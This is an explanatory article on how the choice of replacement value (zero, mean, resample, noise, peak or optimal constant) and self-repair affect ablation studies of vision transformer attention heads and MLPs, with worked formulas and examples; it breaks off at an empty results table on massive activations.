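# Ablation baselines and self-repair in studies of vision transformer components

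## Vision transformer components and what it means to ablate one

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A simple classifier then predicts a label from the result. The layers consist mainly of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Researchers usually study what each of these parts does with a crude test called ablation. They replace the part's output with a value that carries no information about the image, run the rest of the network, and measure how much worse the predictions get.

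Most problems with ablation tests come from the choice of value that replaces a component's output and from how the rest of the network responds to it. Both are hard to understand without knowing the architecture, so it helps to follow one photograph through the network.

### From patches to a label

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, until then mostly a language architecture, to images with as few changes as possible. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, its smallest model, ViT-Base, divides a 224 × 224 photograph into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called a token. The network then puts a class token at the front, which starts as the same learned vector for every image and whose final state represents the whole image. It also adds a position embedding to every token, a learned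 vector that marks the token's place in the sequence. The first of the twelve layers therefore receives 197 tokens.

Each layer applies attention and then an MLP. In ViT-Base, attention consists of twelve heads that run in parallel. For every token, a head computes a set of weights over all 197 tokens, which sum to one, and uses them to average linearly transformed copies of those tokens. Each head works in 768 / 12 = 64 dimensions, and a matrix called the output projection maps the heads' results back to 768. The MLP processes each token separately, so information moves between tokens only in attention. It expands each token's vector to 3,072 hidden units, or neurons, applies a nonlinearity, and shrinks the vector back to 768.

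Both steps add their result to the token's vector and leave what was already there in place. With x for the matrix of token vectors, one layer is

x′ = x + Attention(LN(x))
x″ = x′ + MLP(LN(x′))

Layer normalisation (LN) subtracts the mean of a token's vector, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The residual stream is the running sum, with one vector per token. LN is applied to the copy of this sum that each attention or MLP layer receives, and leaves the sum itself unchanged.

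After the last layer, the network normalises the class token once more, and a linear classifier turns it into logits, one score per class (1,000 for ImageNet, the standard benchmark). The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. CLIP, a family of models that learn from images paired with captions, projects the final class token into a space shared with a text encoder instead of using a linear classifier (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023, *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*). To classify a photograph, the text encoder embeds a sentence such as "An image of a Chihuahua" for every class, and the predicted class is the one whose sentence vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's vector.

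Much of the evidence on ablation comes from language models, which are similar to vision transformers but not identical. Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* lists the differences. In the usual language model, a token can attend only to earlier tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the last one. In a plain vision transformer, every patch can attend to every other, and only the class token feeds the prediction.

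### The final state is a sum

Because every attention layer and every MLP adds its output to the stream, the final class token of ViT-Base (before the last normalisation) is a sum of 25 vectors:

z_final = z₀ + (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₂) + (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₂)

Here z₀ is the initial class token, aₗ is what the attention in layer l added to it, and mₗ is what the MLP added. Interpretability papers on language models usually credit this decomposition to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Gandelsman and colleagues applied it to CLIP's image encoder and split the attention terms further. Each aₗ is a sum over heads, and each head's part is a sum over tokens, so one can measure how much of the output of head 4 in layer 11 came from the patch with the cat's ear. ViT-Base has 12 layers × 12 heads × 197 tokens = 28,368 such attention terms.

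The last normalisation divides the sum of the component outputs by its standard deviation, so a change in one output rescales all the others. The standard fix, which Gandelsman and colleagues also use, is to record the mean and standard deviation during the ordinary run and treat them as constants. The logit for a class then splits into one number per component.

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) points out that the formula is simple for plain vision transformers but does not carry over directly to models that restrict attention to windows or grids.

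The last complication, and the one that makes ablation hard, is that later terms in the sum depend on earlier ones. The vector m₇ is a function of the stream at layer 7, and therefore of every earlier term. Changing a₃ may change every later term.

### Overwriting one term

Suppose the target is a₅, the output of the fifth attention layer. The network runs as usual through layer 4 and computes a₅. The experimenter then replaces a₅ with ã₅, and the MLP of layer 5 and all of layers 6 to 12 compute their outputs from the altered stream. Terms computed before a₅ keep their original values. In *The Hydra Effect*, a study of a language model, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write this in the notation of causal inference as do(A = ã), which means setting the variable A to ã regardless of what normally determines it, then computing everything that depends on A from the new value.

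Replacing a₅ by ã₅ is equivalent to adding the vector Δ = ã₅ − a₅ to the residual stream at that point, a description that Kousar and Zia (2026) use in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. An ablation therefore has a size and a direction, and one can ask whether its size or its direction caused the damage.

The next section covers the choice of ã, which is usually zeros, an average, the same component's output on another image, or noise. "Ablation" can also mean replacing only a component's term in the final sum and leaving all the later terms unchanged, as Gandelsman and colleagues do when they mean-ablate a layer of CLIP. This excludes the layer's effect through later layers, which recomputing them would include.

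Early studies removed attention heads from language models by zeroing them. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) did this one head at a time in a translation transformer and in BERT, a text encoder. Removing a head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder, and for half of those 8 the translations improved. Michel et al. concluded that most heads are redundant given the rest of the model.

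### Unit, site, tokens, metric

"The effect of ablating layer 5" can refer to different experiments in different papers. Every study involves at least four choices besides the replacement value, and not every paper states them all.

The ablated unit can be a single MLP neuron (ViT-Base has 36,864), an attention head (144), an attention layer or an MLP layer (12 each), or a block. "Block" commonly means an attention layer plus its MLP, and Joseph uses it this way. Kousar and Zia also speak of block ablation, but they overwrite only the output of the block's token-mixing module and leave its MLP alone. Ablating a larger unit disturbs the model more. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers and conceded that this was probably too coarse. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, suspected that removing a whole layer was too drastic and ablated single heads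 instead, hoping for cleaner results, but the results were still noisy.

The site is the point in the computation where the replacement goes in. Overwriting the attention weights changes which tokens a head averages, but the head still passes on information from the image. Overwriting the head's output removes that information too. The output can be overwritten before the output projection, in the head's own 64 dimensions, or after it, in the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. For a single head, replacing the output with zeros or the mean has the same effect at either point, because the projection is linear. The results differ for noise, which fills 64 dimensions in one case and 768 in the other. They can also differ when an entire attention layer is zeroed, because if the output projection has a bias term, only zeroing after the projection removes it. Kousar and Zia work after the projection.

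Ablations also differ in which tokens they change. Most overwrite a component's output at every token. Joseph patched a single head (layer 11, head 4) of a plain vision transformer at the class token alone, before the output projection, and this flipped the prediction from tabby cat to Border collie. In the last layer of a class-token model, ablating a head at the class token alone has the same effect on the prediction as ablating it at every token, because whatever the layer adds to the patch tokens never reaches the classifier. In earlier layers, the difference can be large. For example, a head in layer 3 may write useful information only to patch tokens, and later heads may then pass it on to the class token. Ablating the layer 3 head at the class token alone would miss this contribution.

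Readers most easily overlook the choice of metric. Top-1 accuracy changes only when the winning class changes, so it can miss an ablation that makes thousands of predictions slightly worse. The logit of the true class is more sensitive, but adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, which is why Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit first. They track the correct answer, while McGrath and colleagues track whatever answer the unmodified model ranked first, right or wrong. The log-probability of the true class takes the competing classes into account, but it also depends on the model's overall confidence. For example, if a network gives cat, dog and fox logits of 4, 3 and 1 and an ablation halves all of them, the order of the classes stays the same but the probability of cat falls from 0.71 to 0.55.

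Kousar and Zia also measure the rank of the true class among the 1,000 logits (zero when the prediction is correct), because rescaling the logits does not change it. This precaution was useful for MambaVision, a hybrid that combines attention with Mamba, another kind of token-mixing layer. Removing the last attention module from the smallest version raised the average probability of the true class but lowered accuracy, so log-probability alone and accuracy alone would have led to different conclusions about that module.

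### Direct, indirect and total effect

A component can help the right class by writing something into the class token that the classifier uses directly, or by writing something that later components use. McGrath and colleagues define these two effects separately, and a toy network with three components is enough to illustrate both.

In a simple example, components A, B and C, in order of depth, contribute 3, 1 and 2 to the true-class logit for a photograph, for a total of 6. If we replace A with something that contributes 0, B's contribution rises from 1 to 2.5 in response, while C's drops from 2 to 1.5 because C depended on A's output.

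| Run | A | B | C | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | |
| A overwritten, B and C held at their original values | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −3, the direct effect |
| A overwritten, B and C recomputed | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 | −2, the total effect |
| A restored, B and C held at their recomputed values | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 7 | +1, the indirect effect |

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, −2. The direct effect needs no second run of the network, since it comes from A's term in the sum (papers often report it as A's contribution, +3, rather than as the change from removing A, −3). Here the direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the logit is a plain sum. They no longer add up exactly if the final normalisation can change too. If its divisor shrank by a tenth after the ablation, the remaining 4 would become about 4.4 without any further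 change in the components' outputs.

The +1 in the last row is the net of B's gain of 1.5 and C's loss of 0.5. The total effect would be the same if B and C had not changed and A had contributed only 2 to begin with.

A component with zero direct effect can still affect the output indirectly. McGrath and colleagues note that a component can affect the output directly only at the token position from which the model reads that output. In the language model they studied, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. In a class-token vision transformer, whatever a layer writes to the 196 patch tokens can affect the output only through a later attention head.

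### Two ways to misread the damage

If ablating a head lowers accuracy by two points, the drop may not come entirely from losing the information the head supplied. The replacement also shifts the residual stream, possibly to an off-distribution activation, a state that ordinary images rarely or never produce, and that shift may itself disrupt the later layers. Kousar and Zia checked this by adding disturbances of the same size in a scrambled direction. Across the mixing modules of the smallest MambaVision, the real ablations and the scrambled disturbances lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount. In DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer, the two effects differed by several points in some layers, so the problem is serious, but how much it matters depends on the model.

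If accuracy does not fall, the head may be useless, or it may be useful but a later component compensated for its absence, as B partly did in the toy network. The literature calls this compensation self-repair. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review mostly of language models, Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace the difficulty to the usual tests' assumption that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. If two heads do the same job, removing either one lowers accuracy only slightly while removing both lowers it a lot, and experiments on single heads will not reveal this.

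A single ablation can overstate a component's contribution by disturbing the later layers and also understate it because those layers compensate. The measured damage is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the contribution. A replacement that disturbs the later layers less does not stop them from compensating.

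## Zero, mean, resample and noise replacement

The baseline determines how much an ablation disturbs the residual stream and what information the model loses. The easiest way to compare baselines is to split a component's output into a constant part and a part that depends on the image.

### A constant part and an image-dependent part

Take the number that an attention head writes into one channel of one token. Over a reference set of images, this number has an average, m. For a particular image x, the output is then

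a(x) = m + d(x)

where d(x) is the deviation from the average on that image. The deviations average to zero, and v is their variance. The constant part m carries no information about the photograph, since it is the same for every photograph. Later layers may still depend on it, because training can adjust their weights to a constant input just as it adjusts them to a bias term.

Zero ablation removes both the mean m and the image's deviation from it, d(x). Mean ablation removes d(x) and keeps m. Resample ablation also keeps m but replaces d(x) with d(x′), the deviation for another image. Noise ablation substitutes random values that don't correspond to any image, and whether anything like m remains depends on where the experimenter centres the noise.

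*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) illustrates the difference between zero and mean ablation by physically removing components from GPT-2 small, a language model. Zero ablation is equivalent to deleting the component, while mean ablation is equivalent to deleting it and adding a fixed bias vector to the residual stream. In a model with the dimensions of ViT-Base, mean ablation would replace roughly 197,000 weights per head with 768 numbers. Resampling and noise have no such equivalent, because the replacement changes from run to run.

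Zero ablation removes both the constant part of a head's output and the part that varies with the prompt, so a large drop in performance is hard to interpret. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed a few heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that had learned step-by-step reasoning from a larger model. When they chose heads from a circuit for trivia questions, scores on all four of their mathematics and science benchmarks fell to zero. The model may have needed what those heads computed for each prompt, or it may have needed a constant that they supplied on every prompt. Mean ablation of the same heads would help distinguish these explanations because it keeps the constant.

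### How large each disturbance is

The disturbance is Δ = ã − a(x), where ã is the replacement. If ã is a constant c, the expected squared size is

E[Δ²] = E[(c − m − d)²] = (c − m)² + v

The cross term disappears because d averages to zero. Setting c = 0 gives m² + v for zero ablation, and setting c = m gives v for mean ablation. The mean gives a smaller expected squared size than any other constant.

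For resample ablation, the constant parts cancel, so Δ = d(x′) − d(x). If the two images are drawn independently from the same distribution, the variances add up to 2v.

An experimenter can replace a component's output with Gaussian noise or add the noise to it. If the original output has mean m and variance v, replacing it with noise of mean c and variance s² produces an expected squared change of (c − m)² + v + s². Adding noise of mean zero and variance s² produces an expected squared change of s², because the original output cancels when the change is calculated.

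The table gives the values of these formulas for m = 4 and v = 1. The last column is the square root of the expected squared size.

| Replacement | Expected squared size | With m = 4, v = 1 | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | m² + v | 17 | 4.12 |
| Mean | v | 1 | 1.00 |
| Independent resample | 2v | 2 | 1.41 |
| Noise centred on zero, s² = 1 | m² + v + s² | 18 | 4.24 |
| Noise with the component's own mean and variance | 2v | 2 | 1.41 |
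| Noise added to the output, s² = 1 | s² | 1 | 1.00 |

The same formulas hold for a whole output vector after summing over channels, where m² is the squared length of the mean vector and v is the sum of the channel variances.

Resampling disturbs the stream about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) as much as mean ablation. Kousar and Zia explain that mean ablation moves the output by one sample's deviation from the mean, while resampling moves it by the difference between two samples. Resampling removes the current image's deviation and adds another image's. Since the two deviations are unrelated, on average they neither cancel nor reinforce each other, so they combine like two sides of a square, with the diagonal as the total disturbance.

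Resample ablation is in effect mean ablation with a reference set of one image. If the experimenter estimates the mean from n randomly drawn images that do not include the current one, the estimate has a variance of v/n, so the expected squared disturbance is v(1 + 1/n). This is 2v for a single image, as in resample ablation, and 1.25v for 4 images. With 256 images, the size of Kousar and Zia's reference set, it exceeds v by only 0.4%. A mean from very few images also still contains recognisable traces of those images.

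### Which mean?

A description of mean ablation is incomplete without the dimensions averaged over. Kousar and Zia average each channel over images and tokens, so every token receives the same replacement vector. The alternative is to compute a separate mean for each token position.

The choice between a mean per position and a pooled mean matters when a component writes different things at different positions regardless of the image. For example, a head might always mark the border patches. A mean per position preserves this pattern, while a pooled mean erases it. If w is the variance across images at a fixed position and b is the variance of the position means around the pooled mean, the expected squared disturbance is w for a mean per position and w + b for a pooled mean.

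Resampling at the same position has an expected squared size of 2w, twice that of replacement with a per-position mean. The ratio of resampling's expected squared size to that of a pooled mean is 2w / (w + b), so resampling could be the smaller disturbance if b is larger than w. The factor of 1.4 that Kousar and Zia give for their pooled means is therefore accurate only to the extent that position has little effect on a block's average output.

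Pooling has another drawback in a class-token model, where the classifier uses only the class token. With 196 patches and one class token, the pooled mean is almost entirely an average over patches. If a head's usual output at the class token is very different from its usual output at the patches, the class token receives a vector that it would rarely or never receive in the unmodified model.

One can also compute a mean per class and give every photograph of a dog the average output for dogs. This removes the part of the variance v that lies within classes and keeps the part between them, so it tests whether the component supplies anything beyond the class itself. Using the true label is risky because the replacement gives the network the correct answer in a cleaner form than the component did, so an ablation near the end of the network could raise accuracy.

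A narrow reference set has a similar effect by accident. If all the reference images show dogs, the mean contains whatever dogs have in common, and mean ablation removes only what distinguishes one dog photograph from another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, deliberately averages over altered versions of the task's prompts. This preserves what the prompts share, such as their format, and removes the detail that determines the answer.

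### Choosing the other image

Resampling can use a deliberately chosen input instead of a random one. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes counterfactual ablation, in which each input has a partner that differs from it only in what the task depends on. In a standard language task, GPT-2 small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The partner is the same sentence with other names. An equivalent for images would be two photographs with the same background and lighting, one with a cat on the sofa and one with a dog.

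Because the paired images resemble each other, their deviations from the mean are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the expected squared disturbance is 2v(1 − ρ). This equals the disturbance from independent resampling at ρ = 0 and from mean ablation at ρ = 0.5, and is smaller than both above 0.5. Resampling from a well-matched image is therefore a gentler and more specific test than resampling from a random one.

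A drawback of counterfactual ablation is that the replacement still depends on x. Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input, and partial otherwise. Zero, mean and independent resample ablation are total. Counterfactual ablation is partial, because the activation from the image of the dog on the sofa still contains information about the sofa, which may help later layers. Someone also has to construct the pairs. Li and Janson note that in text the method relies heavily on pairs that differ in only a few tokens, and photographs rarely come in pairs that match patch by patch unless someone edits them.

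Papers use these names inconsistently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses "resample ablation" for replacement from a paired input, while Li and Janson, as well as Kousar and Zia, use it for a random draw. The expected effect size can differ by a large factor between the two, so readers need to check which one a paper means.

### Noise in the activation and noise in the input

To put noise in the activation, the experimenter either overwrites the component's output with random numbers or adds random numbers to it. Adding noise is only a partial ablation in Li and Janson's terms, because the original output is still present, and later layers can still extract most of its content if the noise is weak. Overwriting removes the content, but the result may not resemble a real output. Independent noise can match the variance of each channel but lacks the correlations between channels, so a head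 that normally writes in a few directions will write in all of them.

In a different experiment, the experimenter adds noise to the image or its patch embeddings and lets the network process the result. A component's output on the corrupted image can then replace its output in an ordinary run. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) does this for ViT-Base with images made of random pixels. The replacement is an output the head really produces, but only on such images. If the head's outputs have mean m and variance v on ordinary images, and mean m′ and variance v′ on random-pixel images, the expected squared disturbance is (m′ − m)² + v + v′. If the head responds to all random-pixel images in the same way, v′ is near zero and the replacement is effectively a constant, possibly far from the head's usual outputs.

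Input noise is also used in causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues developed for language models. They add noise with three times the embeddings' usual standard deviation to the embeddings of a subject such as "Eiffel Tower", then restore the original output of a few components to see how much of the correct answer ("Paris") returns. Unlike ablation, which measures the damage from removing a component, causal tracing measures how much a component can recover.

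Li and Janson repeated the procedure on GPT-2-XL and compared the noise with a constant that they had trained to limit the damage. The average probability of the correct answer was 30.6% in the unmodified model, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. The constant lowered the probability more than the noise did despite its training, which suggests that the noise had not fully hidden the subject.

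### The peak and the optimal constant

The mean minimises the expected squared size of the disturbance, but a component may never output its mean. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 on 80% of images and 5 on the other 20% has a mean of 1, which it never outputs.

Pochinkov and colleagues therefore propose peak ablation, which sets each neuron to its most common value. They record the neuron's activations over a dataset, sort them into bins of equal width, and use the midpoint of the fullest bin. In the example, the peak is 0, so the expected squared disturbance is (0 − 1)² + 4 = 5, compared with 4 for the mean. However, the peak leaves the neuron's output unchanged on 80% of images, while the mean always changes it.

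They reason that a neuron has a default value when the image contains nothing it responds to, and that ablating it harms the model in two ways. The model loses the neuron's information, which does the same harm whichever constant replaces the neuron's value. The replacement also adds noise, which grows with its distance from the default. In Mistral 7B, a language model, they ablated a random half of the attention neurons (the numbers that heads produce before the output projection). Accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. With resampling from random or generated text, accuracy was at most 27%. In ViT-Base, the effects of the three constants were statistically indistinguishable.

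However, peak ablation chooses each neuron's replacement value separately. Setting two neurons to their most common values can therefore produce a combination that rarely occurs in the intact model.

Li and Janson choose the constant by its consequences. Let M(X) be the unmodified model's prediction for input X, let M(X; a) be its prediction when the component's output is fixed at a, and let L be a loss that measures how far apart the two predictions are. The optimal constant is

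a\* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(X; a), M(X) ) ]

where the average runs over the inputs of the task under study. No formula gives a\* directly, so Li and Janson generally start from the mean and improve it by stochastic gradient descent, with the model's weights frozen.

They prove that no total ablation can have a lower expected loss than replacement with the constant a\*. In a total ablation, the replacement does not depend on the input, so its expected loss is an average of the losses for fixed constants. Each of those losses is at least as large as the loss for a\*, so their average is too. This result covers zero, mean, resampling and input-independent noise replacement.

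Li and Janson divide the damage from ablation into deletion, the loss of information about the input, and spoofing, the insertion of misleading information. Spoofing either makes the model treat the input as a different one or conflicts with what the other components supply. All total ablations delete the same information, so if one does more damage than the optimal constant, the excess must come from spoofing. Li and Janson compared methods for single attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. For the median component, the loss with the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss with zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss with resampling and 33.0% of the loss with mean ablation. If this carries over to other tasks and models, most of the damage in a typical ablation study comes from spoofing.

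The mean is the optimal constant in the special case where the loss is squared distance and the rest of the network is linear in the component's output. In other cases, it can be a poor choice. Suppose a component outputs +1 on half of the images and −1 on the other half, and the next layer uses only the square of this number. Zero and mean ablation both insert 0, so the square, which has always been 1, becomes 0, and the prediction may change. Inserting a constant +1 or resampling keeps the square at 1 and leaves the prediction unchanged, even though both change the component's output more, with an expected squared change of 2 compared with 1 for the mean.

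Optimal ablation also has drawbacks. It needs a separate optimisation for every component, and the result depends on the loss and the images. Because the search runs through all the later layers, it favours constants for which those layers compensate well, so a component with a good backup may look even less important than it does under mean ablation. In their work on circuits, Li and Janson acknowledge a related risk that the method may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They consider it unlikely that a model would keep many such mechanisms idle if the task is complex.

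### Which question each baseline answers

Zero ablation suits pruning because it shows how the model would perform if the component were deleted and nothing else changed. Outside pruning, zero has no special status. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses zero ablation for its main experiments but concedes that zero is arbitrary and that there is no reason to regard it as neutral for the model. Models trained with dropout are a partial exception, because dropout sets random activations to zero during training and later layers can learn to treat a zero as missing information. Li and Janson add that such training encourages the model to spread the same computation over many components, which makes any single one harder to interpret.

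Mean ablation keeps a component's average contribution and tests whether its response to the individual image matters. Resampling tests how well the model performs when the component's output comes from a different image. If the two images are a counterfactual pair, the test is limited to the feature in which they differ. Adding noise measures how much random error the model tolerates at that point in the network, so it tests robustness more than the content of the component's output. Peak ablation tests the effect of fixing each neuron at its most common value, and replacing the output with the optimal constant shows how well the model could perform without the component's information.

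Researchers disagree about whether mean ablation deserves a place on this list or is only a cheap stand-in for resampling. The case for a stand-in goes as follows. What one really wants is the model's behaviour averaged over all the values that the component might have taken. If f is the rest of the network, this is E[f(a(X′))]. Mean ablation computes f(E[a(X′)]) instead, which takes one run per image where the full average takes many. (A single random resample is no more expensive than mean ablation, so the saving exists only in comparison with averaging over many draws.)

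*Causal scrubbing*, a method that Chan and colleagues published in 2022 for testing explanations of neural networks, uses resampling instead of zero or mean ablation. Its appendix argues that the mean may lie outside the range of plausible activations, just as the centre of a ring is not on the ring. Training never constrained the model's behaviour there, so ablation can seem to either harm or help performance. For example, if setting an irrelevant module to its mean happens to raise the model's estimates, mean ablation will seem to do harm on data where the estimates were already too high, and to help where they were too low.

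The remaining reason is that replacing a module's output with a constant removes variation the model may depend on. The appendix describes a hypothetical model trained with dropout that normally uses modules 1 and 2, but falls back on module 3 when module 2 outputs zero. If the mean of module 2 is also zero, then zero and mean ablation both trigger the fallback, and module 2 looks useless. Resampling does not trigger it, so performance drops. The example is somewhat unrealistic, as the appendix notes, but it illustrates a form of self-repair that depends on the baseline.

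The main objection to resampling is that it can add misleading information as well as remove the original information. Li and Janson illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs and distinguishes them using only one component. Without that component's information, the best prediction gives each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component's output comes from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. In a vision transformer, resampling a head may insert evidence for a fire engine into the processing of a cat photograph, in which case some of the resulting damage comes from that evidence rather than from the loss of the head's original output.

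This difference remains even if the logits are a linear function of the component's output. The average logits over many resamples then equal the logits under mean ablation, as the stand-in view predicts. But the usual classification loss, the negative log-probability of the true class, is a convex function of the logits, so its average over the resamples is at least as large as its value at the average logits. Resampling such a component therefore looks at least as harmful as mean ablation.

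Mean ablation is therefore a true stand-in for resampling only in a narrow case. The last MLP layer qualifies if one measures logits and holds the final normalisation fixed, because nothing nonlinear remains between it and the output. For earlier components, the two methods can disagree in either direction. In the example with the square, only mean ablation does damage, while in the classifier with two inputs, resampling does far more. The choice matters little when both methods rank components similarly. A disagreement suggests that the later layers respond to a constant value or to the other image's content, and neither is the same as losing the original information.

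### MLP layers and attention heads

The gap between zero and mean ablation is m², so the choice between them matters most for components with a large constant part. MLP layers are more likely to have one. An MLP layer usually adds the same bias vector to its output at every token of every image. Its nonlinearity also lets positive values through and mostly suppresses negative ones, so its hidden neurons tend to have positive averages, which add another constant to the output. Zeroing the layer removes both constants along with the image-dependent part, so a large drop is weak evidence that the layer was processing the image.

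Attention heads can have a constant part too. A head's attention weights sum to one, so any constant shared by every token's value vector passes through the average unchanged, wherever the head attends. This part is often small. Pochinkov and colleagues found that most attention neurons in RoBERTa, a language model, have roughly symmetric distributions around zero, although a minority do not, and some have two peaks, neither at zero. For a neuron centred on zero, zero ablation and mean ablation are the same.

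Results on small numbers of heads are consistent with this. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads that mattered most for grade-school mathematics in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and by 36.3% with mean ablation. Each figure varied by about six points between samples of the data, so the difference may be noise.

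The choice between mean and zero ablation mattered much more when García-Carrasco and colleagues pruned GPT-2 small to complete three-letter acronyms. With mean ablation, they could remove all but 2 of the 144 heads, or 33% of the model's parameters, and the model still got every test item right. They kept every MLP layer in that case. With zero ablation, accuracy collapsed once they had removed more than about 20% of the parameters. They attribute this to zero ablation giving later components off-distribution inputs.

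Small constants may explain why five heads and 142 heads behave so differently. Suppose each head has m = 0.5 and v = 1. For one head, the expected squared disturbance is 1.25 with zero ablation and 1 with mean ablation. If 100 such heads are removed, their constants point the same way and their deviations are independent, the constants add up to 50. The expected squared disturbance is then 2,600 with zero ablation and 100 with mean ablation. Nobody has shown that the constants in GPT-2 align this way, but even partial alignment would make zero ablation much more disruptive for groups of heads than for single heads.

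All of these formulas require the replacement to be made at the right place, which is easy to get wrong for heads. A common shortcut in code is to zero the 64 channels of the attention module's output that seem to belong to one head. But the output projection has already mixed the heads, so those channels contain contributions from every head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this shortcut with the correct method, which zeroes the head before the projection, on a copying task in GPT-2 small. The effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057 across heads, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The shortcut would fail in ViT-Base for the same reason.

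## How replacements disturb later layers, and how the baselines compare

Two replacements that change the activations by the same amount can do very different amounts of damage, because later layers respond to the whole state they receive, not just to how far it has moved. Training did not determine how these layers respond to off-distribution activations, so a replacement that produces them may do a lot of damage, do almost none, or even seem to help.

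A replacement can take the residual stream off-distribution in two ways. The value may be unusual in itself, such as a zero from a head whose output is never near zero, or it may be common but form an unusual combination with the rest of the stream. For example, two heads may both respond to fur, so their outputs are both high on cats and both low on cars. If an experimenter overwrites one of them with a low value on a cat photograph, the later layers receive one high and one low output, a combination that no photograph produces even though each value is common on its own.

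Every replacement that doesn't depend on the current image has this second problem. If a component's output normally agrees with other parts of the stream, such a replacement must disagree with them on at least some images. The choice of baseline only affects how large the disagreement is and whether the replacement value is plausible by itself.

### What each baseline does to the layers after it

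Zero ablation removes a component's mean output, which later layers may rely on. For example, if a component's output a averages 4, a later neuron might compute max(0, a + r − 4), where r comes from other components and the bias of −4 cancels the mean. Setting a to 0 leaves max(0, r − 4), which is zero unless r exceeds 4. Zero ablation therefore blocks most of r too, and the measured damage includes the loss of information from other components. Mean ablation sets a to 4, so the neuron computes max(0, r) and still passes r on whenever it is positive.

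Zero ablation can also hide a component's effect. For example, a head might lower the logit for "dog" by 1 on every photograph without a dog and write nothing on photographs of dogs. Zeroing it changes nothing on dog photographs, so testing only on those would make the head look useless. Mean ablation with a mixed reference set would lower the dog logit on the same photographs by nearly 1, because most images in the set contain no dog.

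Mean ablation preserves the constant but may insert a value that no image produces. The neuron from the previous section outputs 0 on 80% of images and 5 on the other 20%, so its mean is 1. If a later neuron computes max(0, a − 0.5), where a is the first neuron's output, it normally outputs either 0 or 4.5. Under mean ablation it outputs 0.5 on every image, which adds a weak false signal to the 80% of images that had none. If the later neuron's threshold is 2, mean ablation makes it output 0 everywhere, which changes its output only on the 20% of images that had the signal. The damage therefore depends on a threshold in another layer as well as on what the component computed.

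Mean ablation hides whatever survives in the average, such as the border marks that a separate mean for each position preserves.

A resampled activation is realistic by itself but contradicts the rest of the image, even when it comes from an image of the same class, because two photographs of cats match poorly patch by patch. If a head marks the patches that contain an ear, resampling from another cat photograph will make it mark patches that show carpet in the current one. These contradictions inflate the measured damage from the ablation.

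Resampling understates the damage when activations from the other image also support the right answer. In a test set with two equally common classes, half of the randomly drawn images share the current image's class. On ImageNet, only about one in 1,000 does, although many more come from a related class, such as another breed of dog. The same head can therefore look less important on a two-class test than on ImageNet.

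Noise breaks the correlations between channels. Suppose a head always writes the same number into two channels and a later neuron computes their difference, which is always zero. If each channel has variance v and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the difference is

2v(1 − ρ)

This is 0 for the real head and 2v for independent noise, so a neuron that never responded to the head now responds strongly. The problem is worse if the noise is inserted after the output projection, because a single head in ViT-Base can write only to a subspace of at most 64 dimensions in the 768-dimensional residual stream. Noise that is equally strong in every direction has 704/768, or about 92%, of its expected squared norm in directions the head cannot write to.

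Adding noise to the original output can also make an important head look unimportant. If 64 channels each carry a signal of 1, a later neuron that sums them receives 64. Adding independent noise with standard deviation 1 to each channel gives the sum an error with standard deviation √64 = 8, so noise as large as the signal in each channel changes the sum by only about an eighth.

### Massive activations

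These examples are invented, but real models do have large constants like these. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a few numbers in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than the rest. It calls an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, the largest one averages 2,557 across texts, with a standard deviation of 141, while the median magnitude is about 0.2.

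By the formulas in the previous section, zeroing this activation moves it by about 2,561 (the square root of 2,557² + 141²), about 18 times as far as the 141 it moves when set to its mean. In LLaMA2-13B, where the largest activation averages −1,278 with a standard deviation of 14.6, zeroing moves it 88 times as far as setting it to its mean.

Sun and colleagues overwrote the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear, and let all later layers recompute. They did this with two language models and CLIP's ViT-L image encoder.

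| Model | Measure | Unmodified model | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
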